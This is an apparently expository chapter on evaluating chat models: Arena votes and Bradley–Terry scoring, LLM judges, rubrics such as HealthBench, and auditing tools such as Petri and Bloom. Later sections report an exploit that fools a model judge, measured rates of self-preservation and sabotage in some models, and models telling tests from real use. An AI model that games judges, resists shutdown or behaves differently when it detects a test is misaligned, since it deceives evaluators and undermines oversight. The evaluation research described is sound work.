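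This is a fair warning about using such tests to claim progress on safety. But a high correlation across very unequal models doesn't make two tests interchangeable, because both scores can rise with general ability even if the tests measure different things. A rank correlation of 0.62 also leaves more than half of the variation in Arena ranks unexplained.

The lower half of the table matters more for anyone choosing a model by its benchmark scores. More capable models were more likely to repeat the answer the user favoured, even in a group with a wide range of capability. Calibration error was almost unrelated to accuracy, and was higher in chat models than in base models. High scores can therefore be a reasonable sign that people will generally like a model's responses, but still be uninformative or misleading about particular kinds of behaviour.

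### Ten assistants from one base model

All these models are now old. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected votes on new ones in October 2026 and also removed differences in pretraining. Ten AI agents, each running on a different frontier model, had six days to turn the same 30-billion-parameter NVIDIA base model into an assistant, choosing the data and writing the training code themselves. Visitors to a conference and a website then asked their own questions and voted between two anonymous responses.

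Huang and colleagues measured a model's benchmark progress as the share of the gap in scores between the base model and NVIDIA's own assistant that it had closed, taking the median over 12 benchmarks. This median had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the human ratings, and 0.72 after a correction for length and formatting. With ten models, a correlation of about 0.65 or higher is significant at the 5 percent level.

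The formula would predict a weak correlation if capability came only from pretraining, because the ten models would then barely have differed in it. But the agents' training varied widely in quality, covering between 32 and 76 percent of the distance. Poor post-training can lower both scores and ratings, so $c$ and $s$ in the formula aren't really independent. This fits the evidence from Olmo 3 that the later stages can change benchmark scores a lot.

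The agreement also varied greatly between benchmarks. WildBench, in which a language model grades responses to open-ended requests, had a correlation of 0.95 with the human ratings, but it resembles a win rate more than a test with an answer key. GPQA had a correlation of 0.77, while the competition maths tests AIME 2026 and HMMT had correlations of 0.10 and −0.30. The model with the best AIME score had learned to reason at great length, and people ranked it eighth of ten. The median length of a model's answers predicted its uncorrected rating (0.78) slightly better than its benchmark progress did.

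In a second stage, each agent received the votes on its own model and had three more days to improve it. The correlation between progress and style-corrected ratings fell to 0.30. With so few models, chance could explain both the earlier strong correlation and the fall.

The changes between the two stages are more relevant to a developer deciding whether to release an update, and for these the correlation was −0.19, effectively none. One model, whose median answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens, gained 172 rating points relative to NVIDIA's assistant even after the style correction, but its benchmark progress rose by only 4 percentage points. Another gained 68 rating points while its progress fell by 18 percentage points, mostly because many of its answers no longer ended in the format that the scoring programs require. A developer who relied on the benchmarks would have rejected the second update.

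### From an average to one person's choice

Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, studied individual choices, whereas correlations across models average over many responses and many people. They analysed 128,317 votes on 105 models, cast in 2024 and 2025 on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena). They modelled each vote as a function of the accuracy of the two responses (as scored by a language model), their style, the prompt, differences in taste between users, and a fixed effect for each language model that captures whatever else people like about it.

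A model that scored ten points higher on a benchmark index from Artificial Analysis had only a 53 percent chance of winning a vote when the responses were equal in accuracy and style. This comparison understates the value of a high score because it holds accuracy constant, and models with higher scores also tend to give more accurate responses. In a simpler version of the analysis, leaving out the features of the responses roughly doubled the effect of the index. If the effect in the main analysis also doubled, the chance of winning would be about 56 percent, which is still close to even.

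This is partly because responses from the same model vary so much. Differences between models' averages accounted for only 9 percent of the variation in judged accuracy. A benchmark averages over thousands of questions, so it can rank two models correctly even if the better one often gives the worse response to individual prompts.

People also want different things. On average, users slightly preferred a response with a table, but an estimated 42 percent preferred the same response without one, and 46 percent disliked emoji. Fradkin and colleagues simulated users with these tastes and gave each a choice of ten models' responses to the same prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro was best for the average user, but a different model was the best single choice for 53 percent of the simulated users.

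Picking the best response for each user and prompt beat always using Gemini 65 percent of the time, even though the models picked had a lower average index score (63, compared with 70 for Gemini). The 65 percent is a forecast from past votes, since no real users compared these selections. Some of the advantage comes from having ten responses to choose from, since picking the best of ten Gemini responses for each user beat a single Gemini response 61 percent of the time.

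## Comparing responses by human votes and by model judges

Fradkin and colleagues analysed Arena's votes individually, but most people see them combined into a ranking. A user types a request, two anonymous models respond, and the user picks the better response before learning which models wrote them. Arena (2026) had collected more than 82 million of these votes by June 2026. In AlpacaEval and similar tests, a language model picks the better response, which is much cheaper but makes it less clear whose preferences the results reflect.

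### From votes to scores

The simplest way to rank models is by the share of votes they win, but this favours a model that is compared with weak opponents. Suppose model A beats B in 60 of 100 votes, B beats C in 320 of 400, and A is never compared with C. B has won 72 percent of its votes and A only 60 percent, so B would rank first despite losing to A.

The Bradley–Terry model, which DPO applies to pairs of responses, takes the opponents into account. It gives each language model $i$ a positive strength $\pi_i$ and assumes that

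$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\pi_j}=\sigma(\beta_i-\beta_j),\qquad\beta_i=\log\pi_i.$$

The evaluator looks for the strengths that make the actual votes most probable. Only the ratios between strengths matter, so C's can be 1.

| Model | Share of votes won | Strength | Score, with C at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 6 | 1,311 |
| B | 72% | 4 | 1,241 |
| C | 20% | 1 | 1,000 |

The scores use the chess rating scale, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. A now ranks first, and its predicted win rate against C, based on the strengths, is 86 percent, although nobody has compared the two. A lead of 10 points means winning 51.4 percent of votes, so models with adjacent ranks can be almost impossible to tell apart in use.

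The prediction for A and C depends on people's preferences fitting a single scale. If A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, each in 60 of 100 votes, the best fit would give all three the same strength and predict an even split for every pair.

Uneven vote counts across models are a more practical problem. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports a test of several rating systems on held-out votes. Bradley–Terry was accurate only when each model had a similar number of comparisons, while Glicko, a system from e-sports, gave the most consistent results. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the company has given less weight to frequent matchups since July 2025, which widened the confidence intervals and produced more ties.

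LMArena, as the company then called itself, also began publishing a range of possible ranks for each model. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own. In the company's example, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three versions of Claude could each have ranked first.

### Adjusting for style

One reason that Arena's *FAQ* gives for using Bradley–Terry is that it is easy to extend. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added the style of the two responses to the formula:

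$$P(\text{left wins})=\sigma\Big(\beta_{\text{left}}-\beta_{\text{right}}+\sum_k\gamma_k z_k\Big).$$

Each $z_k$ measures how the two responses differ in one feature, which is either length in tokens or the number of headings, bold phrases or lists. The coefficient $\gamma_k$ is the effect of that feature on votes and is the same for all models. The length difference is divided by the two responses' combined length, so 20 tokens against 40 counts for much more than 500 against 520. The fit estimates $\beta$ and $\gamma$ together, and the $\beta$ values become the adjusted scores.

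Length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues later added emoji and emotional tone to the features.

The adjustment can't establish that a model won because of its style. Li and colleagues point out that a response that explains its reasoning is likely to be longer and better. If longer responses are usually more complete, the length coefficient includes some of the effect of completeness, and the adjusted score penalises a model for being thorough. A randomised experiment that varied length and kept the content fixed would settle this, and Li and colleagues hoped to run one.

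The size of these effects also depends on the setting. Arena went back to unadjusted scores for its search leaderboard in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there. In May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. Voters in these chats favoured the response on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier turns. Arena added a term to the formula to correct for each bias. Human votes therefore need some of the same corrections as votes by language models.

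### Private tests and Arena's reply

Developers can also gain an advantage before a model appears on the leaderboard. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited about 2 million votes on 243 models and found that some companies tested many private versions on Arena and published a score only for the one they released. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

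A measured score is a model's true score plus noise, so the highest of several measured scores is too high on average. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11. The highest score among ten identical copies would be about 17 points too high on average, because the largest of ten normally distributed errors averages 1.54 standard errors.

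Arena replied that the two scores were within each other's margins of error. This is true, but the selection argument relies only on noise, so the difference doesn't have to be significant. Arena's objection to the simulations is stronger. Singh and colleagues chose how much the simulated models varied, which determined the size of the gain. Their paper also reports the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 from 20 in another. Arena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling towards zero as new votes arrive.

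New votes remove the gain from luck but not the gain from choosing among versions that really differ. Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. Arena considers this kind of selection useful because it helps developers find their best model. Arena's initial response on Twitter disappointed Willison, who thought it skipped over the incentive to submit dozens of models and publish only the best score.

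Llama 4 shows that developers might select for human preference. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made clear that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the version that Meta had released to the public.

The two sides also disagreed about access. Arena said its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as its capacity allowed. The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* still describes the practice as undisclosed and says it benefits a handful of companies. Arena's April policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), still allows developers to test several private versions. After release, a model tested this way carries a "preliminary" label until it receives enough new votes. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models.

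Retiring models can also distort the rankings. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, usually without announcing it. They simulated four models whose strengths differed between two kinds of task, while users gradually moved from one kind to the other. Retiring one model halfway through changed the order of the others. Giving less weight to frequent matchups wouldn't fully correct this, because the retired model has no votes on the newer requests.

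Testing on Arena also gives developers conversations they can use as training data. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter base model by supervised fine-tuning, each with a different share of Arena conversations in its training data. GPT-4o then compared each copy's responses with those of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena users.

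| Share of Arena data | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5 | 66.5 |
| 30% | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70% | 49.9 | 65.9 |

The win rate more than doubled while MMLU fell slightly. Arena objected that this experiment used a language model as the judge instead of human votes, so it doesn't show that the copies would have gained as much on the real leaderboard. It still clearly shows that training can change a win rate while leaving a knowledge benchmark almost unchanged. Singh and colleagues call the gain overfitting, but some of it may have been real improvement at answering the kinds of requests Arena users make.

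### A language model as the judge

To use an LLM judge, an evaluator writes a prompt containing a request, a response from a reference model, a response from the model under test, and instructions on what makes a response good. The judge picks the better response or gives a graded verdict, such as "much better" or "slightly better". The evaluator repeats the comparison with the responses in the opposite order and combines the verdicts on all the requests into a win rate or a Bradley–Terry score.

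In Arena-Hard-Auto, the automatic test built on the Arena-Hard requests, the judge first writes its own answer to the request, then reasons about the two responses and gives a verdict on a five-point scale (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, *Style Outweighs Substance*, 2024). It judges each of the 500 requests twice, swapping the order of the responses, so each model receives 1,000 verdicts. The choice of reference model and the wording of the judge's instructions affected the results most. Replacing the requests with questions from non-technical Reddit forums hardly changed the ranking, which is unexpected for a test meant to measure skill at hard technical requests.

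Swapping the order of the two responses matters because judges often favour one position. Suppose that over 100 requests a judge prefers model A in both orders 30 times, model B in both orders 18 times, and whichever response comes first the other 52 times. A's win rate is 82 percent if its responses always come first and 30 percent if they always come second. Averaging the two orders gives 56 percent, and counting only the consistent verdicts gives 62.5 percent.

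In *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025) had GPT-4o judge each pair of responses in both orders, without reasoning first. Its two verdicts conflicted on 58 percent of the comparisons for AlpacaEval's requests and 51 percent for Arena-Hard's. Many of these pairs were probably too similar for either response to be clearly better. Averaging the two verdicts removes the advantage of position, but about half of the averaged verdicts then provide very little information about the responses.

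### The length correction in AlpacaEval 2

AlpacaEval 2 compares a model's responses to 805 requests with those of a 2023 version of GPT-4, and a GPT-4 model is also the judge. Dubois and colleagues introduced its correction for length in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024). For a tested model $m$, reference model $b$ and request $x$, they fitted

$$P(m\text{ wins on }x)=\sigma\Big(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi\tanh\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s}+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big).$$

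Here $\theta_m-\theta_b$ is the general difference between the models, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of their responses, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference in length. The coefficient $\phi$ is the effect of length, and the tanh function limits how much a very long response can gain. The last term accounts for the difficulty of each request, $\gamma_x$, which may affect the two models differently. The corrected win rate is the predicted probability averaged over all requests, with the length term set to zero.

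Suppose $\theta_m-\theta_b=0.2$ and $\phi=0.8$, and ignore the difficulty term. When the tested model's response is longer by one standard deviation, it has a 69 percent chance of winning. With the length term set to zero, the chance is 55 percent.

The 55 percent is a forecast for responses that the model didn't write, ones as long as the reference model's. It assumes that changing the length of the model's responses wouldn't change their quality. But a model that needs the extra words to explain a proof would do worse than the forecast, and one that pads its responses might do better. The estimate is also unreliable for a model whose responses are nearly always much longer than the reference model's, because the length term then hardly varies and the data can't separate the effect of length from the model's general advantage.

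Dubois and colleagues found that correcting for length raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. This suggests that AlpacaEval's model judge favoured longer responses more strongly than human voters did. It doesn't show that the corrected win rate measures quality independently of length, because Arena's own scores had no length adjustment at the time.

### What judges penalise

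Feuer and colleagues also tested how much things other than length affect a judge's scores. They took the responses of the top-scoring model in their comparison, a Llama 3 8B model trained with DPO, and altered all of them in one way at a time. For the factually wrong version, they changed one important fact in each response by hand. For the other versions, they told GPT-4o-mini to rewrite the responses without changing the facts. The table shows how much of its Arena-Hard score the model lost with each change.

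| Change to the responses | Score lost |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, plain wording | 8% |
| One important fact wrong | 13% |
| As short as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

These results are good evidence that tone affected the judge's scores more than accuracy did, because the researchers edited the responses and could compare the scores before and after. However, the sarcasm ran through each response, while the error changed only one fact. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, was also a small model that may have missed many of the errors. A stronger judge might have detected more of them while giving tone just as much weight.

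In another experiment, judges gave each response an overall verdict and separate verdicts on five criteria. Across models, the style score correlated at 0.999 with the overall score, on average over four judges. The correlation was 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness. Feuer and colleagues infer that judges give style the most weight, but a judge's overall preference for a response may also raise that response's style score.

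They then built SOS-Bench, which combines 19 existing tests of knowledge, instruction following and safety, all with answer keys. They found that LLM judges' preferences did not correlate with scores in any of these three areas. The models in the judging experiments were mostly versions of Llama 3 8B, so their capabilities probably varied little, which weakens correlations between benchmarks and preferences. In a separate comparison of eight leading models, Arena-Hard's scores correlated at 0.81 with Chatbot Arena's, but only at 0.51 and 0.40 with those of LiveBench and HELM, two collections of tests with answer keys. With eight models, a correlation below about 0.71 could easily be due to chance.

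### Exploits, shared tastes and repairs

Model judges can give a high win rate even to irrelevant responses. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Zheng, Pang and colleagues submitted the same text in reply to every request. The text imitated the layout of the judge's prompt, which made the judge misidentify what it was comparing. It achieved a length-corrected win rate of 86.5 percent on AlpacaEval 2. Anyone who read the responses would notice this trick at once, but training against a judge could find subtler ones.

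Model judges may also favour their own writing. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) fine-tuned models to recognise their own outputs. The better a model became at this, the more strongly it preferred its own text. This is a particular concern for AlpacaEval 2, where the judge and the reference model are both versions of GPT-4.

Some evaluators now use several judges. According to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026), in November Arena began using judges from several laboratories for its Alignment Index, which counts unauthorised actions and other failures by AI agents. The index records a failure only if most of the judges agree. This should reduce favouritism towards any one laboratory's models, but it can't remove a mistake that all the judges make.

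Judges from different laboratories may well make the same mistakes. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, asked models whether summaries were faithful to the articles they summarised. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed 89 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for human raters. Yet the best language model's verdicts correlated with the human ratings at only 0.50, while an older, more specialised model trained on such ratings reached 0.59.

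Arena took a similar approach with AutoEval, launched in July 2026, which scores new models with a reward model trained on millions of human votes. Arena reports that the reward model predicts votes 8 to 10 percent more accurately than Gemini 3 and GPT-5 do as judges. After training on votes up to the end of April, it scored models released later, and its ranking had a correlation above 0.98 with the ranking from live votes. It is better than a general-purpose judge at predicting what Arena users like, but it would also reproduce any tendency those users have to favor confident or attractively formatted mistakes.

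### Judges as a guide to training

A reward model in RLHF evaluates responses, as a judge does, but the language model is trained on its scores, so the reward model's mistakes can affect the language model's responses. Developers usually test reward models on pairs of responses where they know which one is preferred or correct. But doing well on these pairs doesn't guarantee a good language model after training.

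In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2025) trained language models against different reward models, had people vote on the results, and looked for the measures of a reward model that best predicted the votes. Repeating the full experiment for every new reward model would be too expensive, so they built a benchmark, PPE, that applies 12 such measures. It draws on 16,038 response pairs with human votes and on 2,555 prompts, each with 32 responses marked right or wrong.

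Researchers can also use model judges to compare training methods. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained three small models with six methods on versions of the same preference data. The methods included PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF; SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model; KTO, which learns from single responses labelled good or bad; and ORPO, which adds a preference term to SFT. GPT-5.4-mini scored the models' responses out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of requests with follow-up questions.

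| Method | SmolLM3 3B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.84 | 6.33 | 7.35 |
| DPO | 4.70 | 6.45 | 7.39 |
| GRPO | 4.69 | 6.36 | 7.35 |
| KTO | 4.70 | 6.31 | 7.28 |
| PPO | 4.94 | 6.23 | 7.37 |
| SimPO | 4.59 | 6.62 | 7.33 |
| ORPO | 4.70 | 2.12 | 5.41 |

Apart from ORPO's two large falls, no average moved by more than 0.3. These small changes are compatible with the large gains in win rate that Olmo 3 made during DPO, because Sinha and colleagues started from models that had already been through instruction training and changed only a small set of added parameters. Grades can also miss differences that comparisons detect, since a judge that gives two responses 7 out of 10 may still consistently prefer one of them.

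DPO and KTO had different effects on the internal activations of Llama and Qwen, although the judge's averages for the two methods differed by less than 0.15. Sinha and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell preferred from rejected responses using these activations. This became harder after DPO and easier after KTO. It is unclear whether a user would notice this internal difference.

### Whether good judges write well

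If models that write well also judge well, an evaluator could rank them by testing their judgement, without scoring their writing. Liu and colleagues tested this connection by ranking 15 models in two ways. They ranked the models as writers by how often GPT-4o chose their responses over a reference model's. They ranked them as judges by how often they picked the same response as GPT-4o from a pair, corrected for chance agreement. The two rankings correlated at 0.84 on AlpacaEval's requests and 0.97 on Arena-Hard's.

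These figures exclude the comparisons on which GPT-4o gave inconsistent verdicts, and the correlation was much lower with them included. Both rankings also used GPT-4o's judgments as the standard. A model that shared GPT-4o's preferences would write responses that GPT-4o rated highly and would agree with its verdicts, even if those preferences were poor.

A comparison with human votes makes it less likely that this explanation is complete. Liu and colleagues turned the judging task into a benchmark called AlignEval, in which a model only has to say which of two responses is better. Combined with IFEval, the test of exact instructions, it had a rank correlation of 0.94 with Chatbot Arena across 23 models. AlignEval is scored against an answer key and doesn't use the model's own answers to users' requests, so in this respect it resembles MMLU. A benchmark of this kind can evidently track people's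 preferences quite closely, at least across models that differ a lot in capability.

The DPO experiment by He and colleagues showed that the connection may not hold while a single model is training. AlignEval is therefore better suited to comparing finished models from different families than to choosing a checkpoint.

### Better writing or a closer match to taste

For many requests, good writing is hard to separate from what readers prefer. Someone who asks for an email to a colleague is well placed to say which of two drafts they would rather send, and layout and tone are part of what makes a draft good. Arena similarly argues that rewarding style isn't a mistake, because a chat assistant has to communicate well. Judges' scores also fall when writing breaks down, as ORPO's did on Llama, from 6.33 to 2.12. Rankings by LLM judges broadly agree with those from people who voted on their own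 requests, which is the best evidence that win rates measure something more general than one judge's taste.

This agreement doesn't show that people and judges notice mistakes. Since July 2026, Arena has tested human votes more directly by using AI agents with web search to check over 2 million factual claims from responses in its comparisons. In text conversations, responses averaged about five checkable claims, of which 87 percent were true, leaving roughly two false claims for every three responses. The response with the more accurate claims wins the comparison on factuality, and a response that makes no claims can't lose.

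Scores for factuality and human preference had only a weak positive correlation across models. Most of the models that people liked best lost points as Arena gave factuality more weight. Adding a second measure usually causes some decline, because the top models on one measure seldom lead by as much on another. But the pattern also differed between companies. People generally preferred Anthropic's models, while OpenAI's newest models were generally more accurate, and Google's Gemini 2.5 models were more accurate than their successors.

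The factuality score is also biased, since a model can score well by saying little. Arena therefore combines it with the votes, giving it a default weight of 25 percent, and users have to turn on the combined ranking. Even so, the weak correlation is the strongest evidence that a higher win rate can reflect taste rather than quality, because it comes from real requests and concerns a fault that users would presumably care about if they noticed it.

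A large difference in win rate, such as the one between Olmo 3's stories and its base model's, therefore probably reflects a real difference in writing. A lead of a few points between two strong models is much weaker evidence, because it could come from longer responses, a friendlier tone or a better choice among private versions. The votes alone aren't enough to distinguish these from a better answer.

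## Testing stated properties with rubrics, simulated conversations and matched checkpoints

A judge who only picks the better of two responses doesn't have to explain the choice, so the resulting score combines length, tone and accuracy. An evaluator can separate them by choosing a property in advance and checking every response for it. The property may be something a good response contains, such as a warning about a drug, or a behavior, such as giving in to a user who is wrong.

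### Grading against a rubric

A rubric is a list of criteria, each worth a number of points. Someone who knows the subject writes it for one particular request, with positive points for things a good response does and negative points for mistakes. A grader, usually a language model, then decides separately whether the response meets each criterion. If criterion $i$ is worth $p_i$ points, and $m_i$ is 1 when the response meets it and 0 otherwise, the score is

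$$s=\frac{\sum_i p_i m_i}{\sum_i \max(p_i,0)}.$$

The denominator is the most points a response could earn. Here is an invented rubric for the user whose colleague took credit for the user's analysis, with verdicts on two drafts of the email.

| Criterion | Points | Draft 1 | Draft 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States plainly what happened in the meeting | +6 | yes | yes |
| Is shorter than 150 words | +4 | yes | no |
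| Suggests talking in person | +2 | yes | no |
| Invents a detail of the meeting | −6 | yes | no |
| Accuses the colleague of doing it on purpose | −4 | no | no |
| Score | | 6/12 = 0.50 | 6/12 = 0.50 |

Draft 1 is a neat email that describes an event that never happened, and draft 2 is accurate but too long. They get the same score because the rubric adds up points, so strengths can offset a serious fault. If the rubric's author hadn't thought to check for invented details, draft 1 would have scored 1.00.

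HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health advice, is probably the best-known benchmark of this kind. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) describes its 5,000 conversations, each with a rubric written by physicians. One criterion gives 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections. Another takes off 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. According to *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), the overall score is the formula above averaged over all conversations, with an average below 0 raised to 0 and one above 1 lowered to 1. Each criterion belongs to one of five categories: accuracy, completeness, awareness of context, quality of communication, and following instructions.

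Category scores can show where responses fall short, which a win rate can't. Agnoli and colleagues put 3,611 of the questions to Google and graded the AI Overviews that appeared above the search results. The overviews earned 54.2 percent of the available points for accuracy but only 21.6 percent for completeness. Of the overviews whose rubrics listed a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2 percent made such a claim.

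OpenAI's GPT-4.1 grades the responses. Agnoli and colleagues compared its grades with physicians' grades on 3,000 examples, using macro-F1, a measure of agreement that gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" verdicts. GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians slightly more (0.707) than the physicians agreed with one another (0.681). The grader is therefore about as reliable as another physician, but physicians often disagree about whether a response meets a criterion.

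Random mistakes in grading largely cancel out over thousands of criteria, but consistent ones don't. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, compared its usual grader with GPT-5.1, which graded all 11 models more strictly but ranked them in much the same order. Scores from different graders are therefore not comparable, even on the same rubrics.

Model rankings can also stay stable when many individual verdicts are wrong. Hisada and colleagues graded 18 models on 79 HealthBench consultations, using both a plain machine translation and a version that Japanese physicians had adapted to Japan's health system, for example by replacing a foreign emergency number with 119. About 91 percent of the pairs of models were in the same order under both versions (a Kendall correlation of 0.817). But the verdict changed on 17.7 percent of the criteria that the adaptation had modified, compared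 with 7.3 percent when the same grading was repeated. The plain translation would be adequate for choosing a model but much less reliable for identifying what was wrong with a particular answer.

Longer responses still have an advantage under rubrics, because a response that mentions more things can meet more criteria. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports that HealthBench Professional, a later set of 525 cases from clinicians, adjusts its scores for length. Scores also depend on which criteria the rubric includes. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three students of Korean language and literature graded 24 essays by models and six by school students on a 100-point rubric. The models' essays scored higher, which the paper attributes to what the rubric rewards rather than to better writing in every respect.

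### Professionals compare finished work

For longer work, an evaluator can ask people in the relevant profession to compare whole documents. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) built 1,320 tasks from the actual work of professionals in 44 occupations. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average and require work such as spreadsheets, reports and slide decks. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation read the request, ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work and justified their choices. Each comparison took over an hour.

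Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the models tested in 2025, won or tied in 47.6 percent of its comparisons with a human expert. Graders rated Claude best on appearance, such as slide layout, and GPT-5 best on accuracy. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, including black squares in more than half of its PDFs. When the researchers prompted GPT-5 to check its files, the black squares disappeared and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points, with no change in the model's knowledge.

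GDPval's comparisons are not perfectly blind. Patwardhan and colleagues removed the models' names from the files, but OpenAI's models often used em dashes, and Grok's outputs sometimes identified it by name. The tasks also include all the necessary information, whereas people at work often have to find out what the client wants.

Two experts agreed on 71 percent of comparisons, and an automated grader agreed with experts on 66 percent. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) replaced the experts with a small Gemini model and checked its consistency by comparing it with two other models. The three agreed on 72 to 77 percent of verdicts, but this is not evidence that they would agree with experts.

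### Stories and long reports

Recent evidence on creative writing is a good reason to keep human readers in evaluations. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected ratings of 100 stories written by people and 100 written by language models, without telling the raters which were which. Human readers rated the two groups almost equally creative, with averages of 3.16 out of 5 for the human stories and 3.27 for the AI stories. A model judge gave every AI story a 5 for creativity and the human stories an average of 4.90.

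A judge that gives every AI story the top mark cannot be used to compare two AI models. It did little better on the human stories, where its creativity ratings correlated with readers' at only 0.23 and its surprise ratings at 0.01. The mismatch can be even larger in technical writing. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human-written literature reviews above AI-written ones, but the model judge rated the human reviews more than 2,000 Elo points below GPT-5.2's for overall usefulness.

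Asking a judge to choose between two texts avoids the problem of identical top marks. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested eight judge configurations on pairs of long creative texts. On average, the judges agreed with people 57.7 percent of the time without a rubric and 57.8 percent with one. But on one set of research reports, a rubric raised agreement from 54.8 to 70.8 percent. A rubric probably helps more with reports because people can state most of what they want from a report.

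Even for reports, judges can reward broad coverage that doesn't answer the question. In one case from Chen and colleagues, a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a molecule whose orientation was uncertain. The response was about 12,000 tokens long but included only a few sentences on the orientation. The judge gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87.

According to the survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), model ratings agree well with human ratings when they rank whole story-writing systems, but only weakly or moderately on individual stories. This gives some support for using model ratings to compare systems. The agreement may not hold for two checkpoints from neighbouring training stages, because they may be much more alike than the systems in such rankings.

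### A model that plays the user

Rubrics and comparisons usually assess finished text, but some behavior appears only as a conversation develops. The two-turn test of sycophancy used fixed objections, while real users argue for longer and react to the model's replies. In an automated audit, a second language model plays the user.

Anthropic released an auditing tool of this kind, Petri, in October 2025. The researcher writes a short description of a situation, called a seed. One built-in seed is about sycophancy towards a user in a manic episode. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the auditor model invents the user from the seed, writes a system prompt for the model under test and holds a multi-turn conversation with it. The auditor can also make up tools and their results, or go back to an earlier point and try a different approach. A judge model then scores the transcript.

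In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditor models tested each target model on 181 seed instructions. Three judge models, one each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, scored every transcript, which gave 1,086 sets of scores per target. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. It later handed the tool over to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that other developers would see Petri's results as neutral.

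Petri tests for many kinds of bad behaviour at once. Anthropic built a companion tool, Bloom, to measure how often a single behaviour occurs. Bloom analyses the researcher's description of the behaviour, generates situations that might provoke it, and runs them with the model under test. A judge then scores each transcript from 0 to 10, and the main metric is the share of conversations that score 7 or higher. A low rate for one behaviour seems to be a poor guide to the rates for others. Kimi K2 Thinking, for example, went along with a user's delusions in only 2 percent of conversations, but its rates for self-preservation, sabotage under instruction and favouring itself were between 42 and 74 percent.

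To validate the judge, Anthropic's researchers labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rank correlation with the human scores, at 0.86. GPT-5 reached only 0.47 and the lowest correlation was 0.23, so the choice of judge matters a great deal. Because 0.86 is the best of 11 results on a small sample, a repeat with new transcripts would probably give a somewhat lower figure.

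In a second check, they gave Claude models system prompts that produced ten unusual habits, such as flattery, and tested whether Bloom could tell the altered models from the ordinary ones. It succeeded for nine. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model did about as often. Most of these planted habits produced large differences, but a training stage might change a model's behavior much less.

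### Models that recognise a test

All these methods depend on a model behaving in a test as it would in use. A model that recognises the test might behave better than usual, or worse because it infers that nothing real is at stake. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts from tests and real use and asked them to tell the two apart. The score was the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial families.

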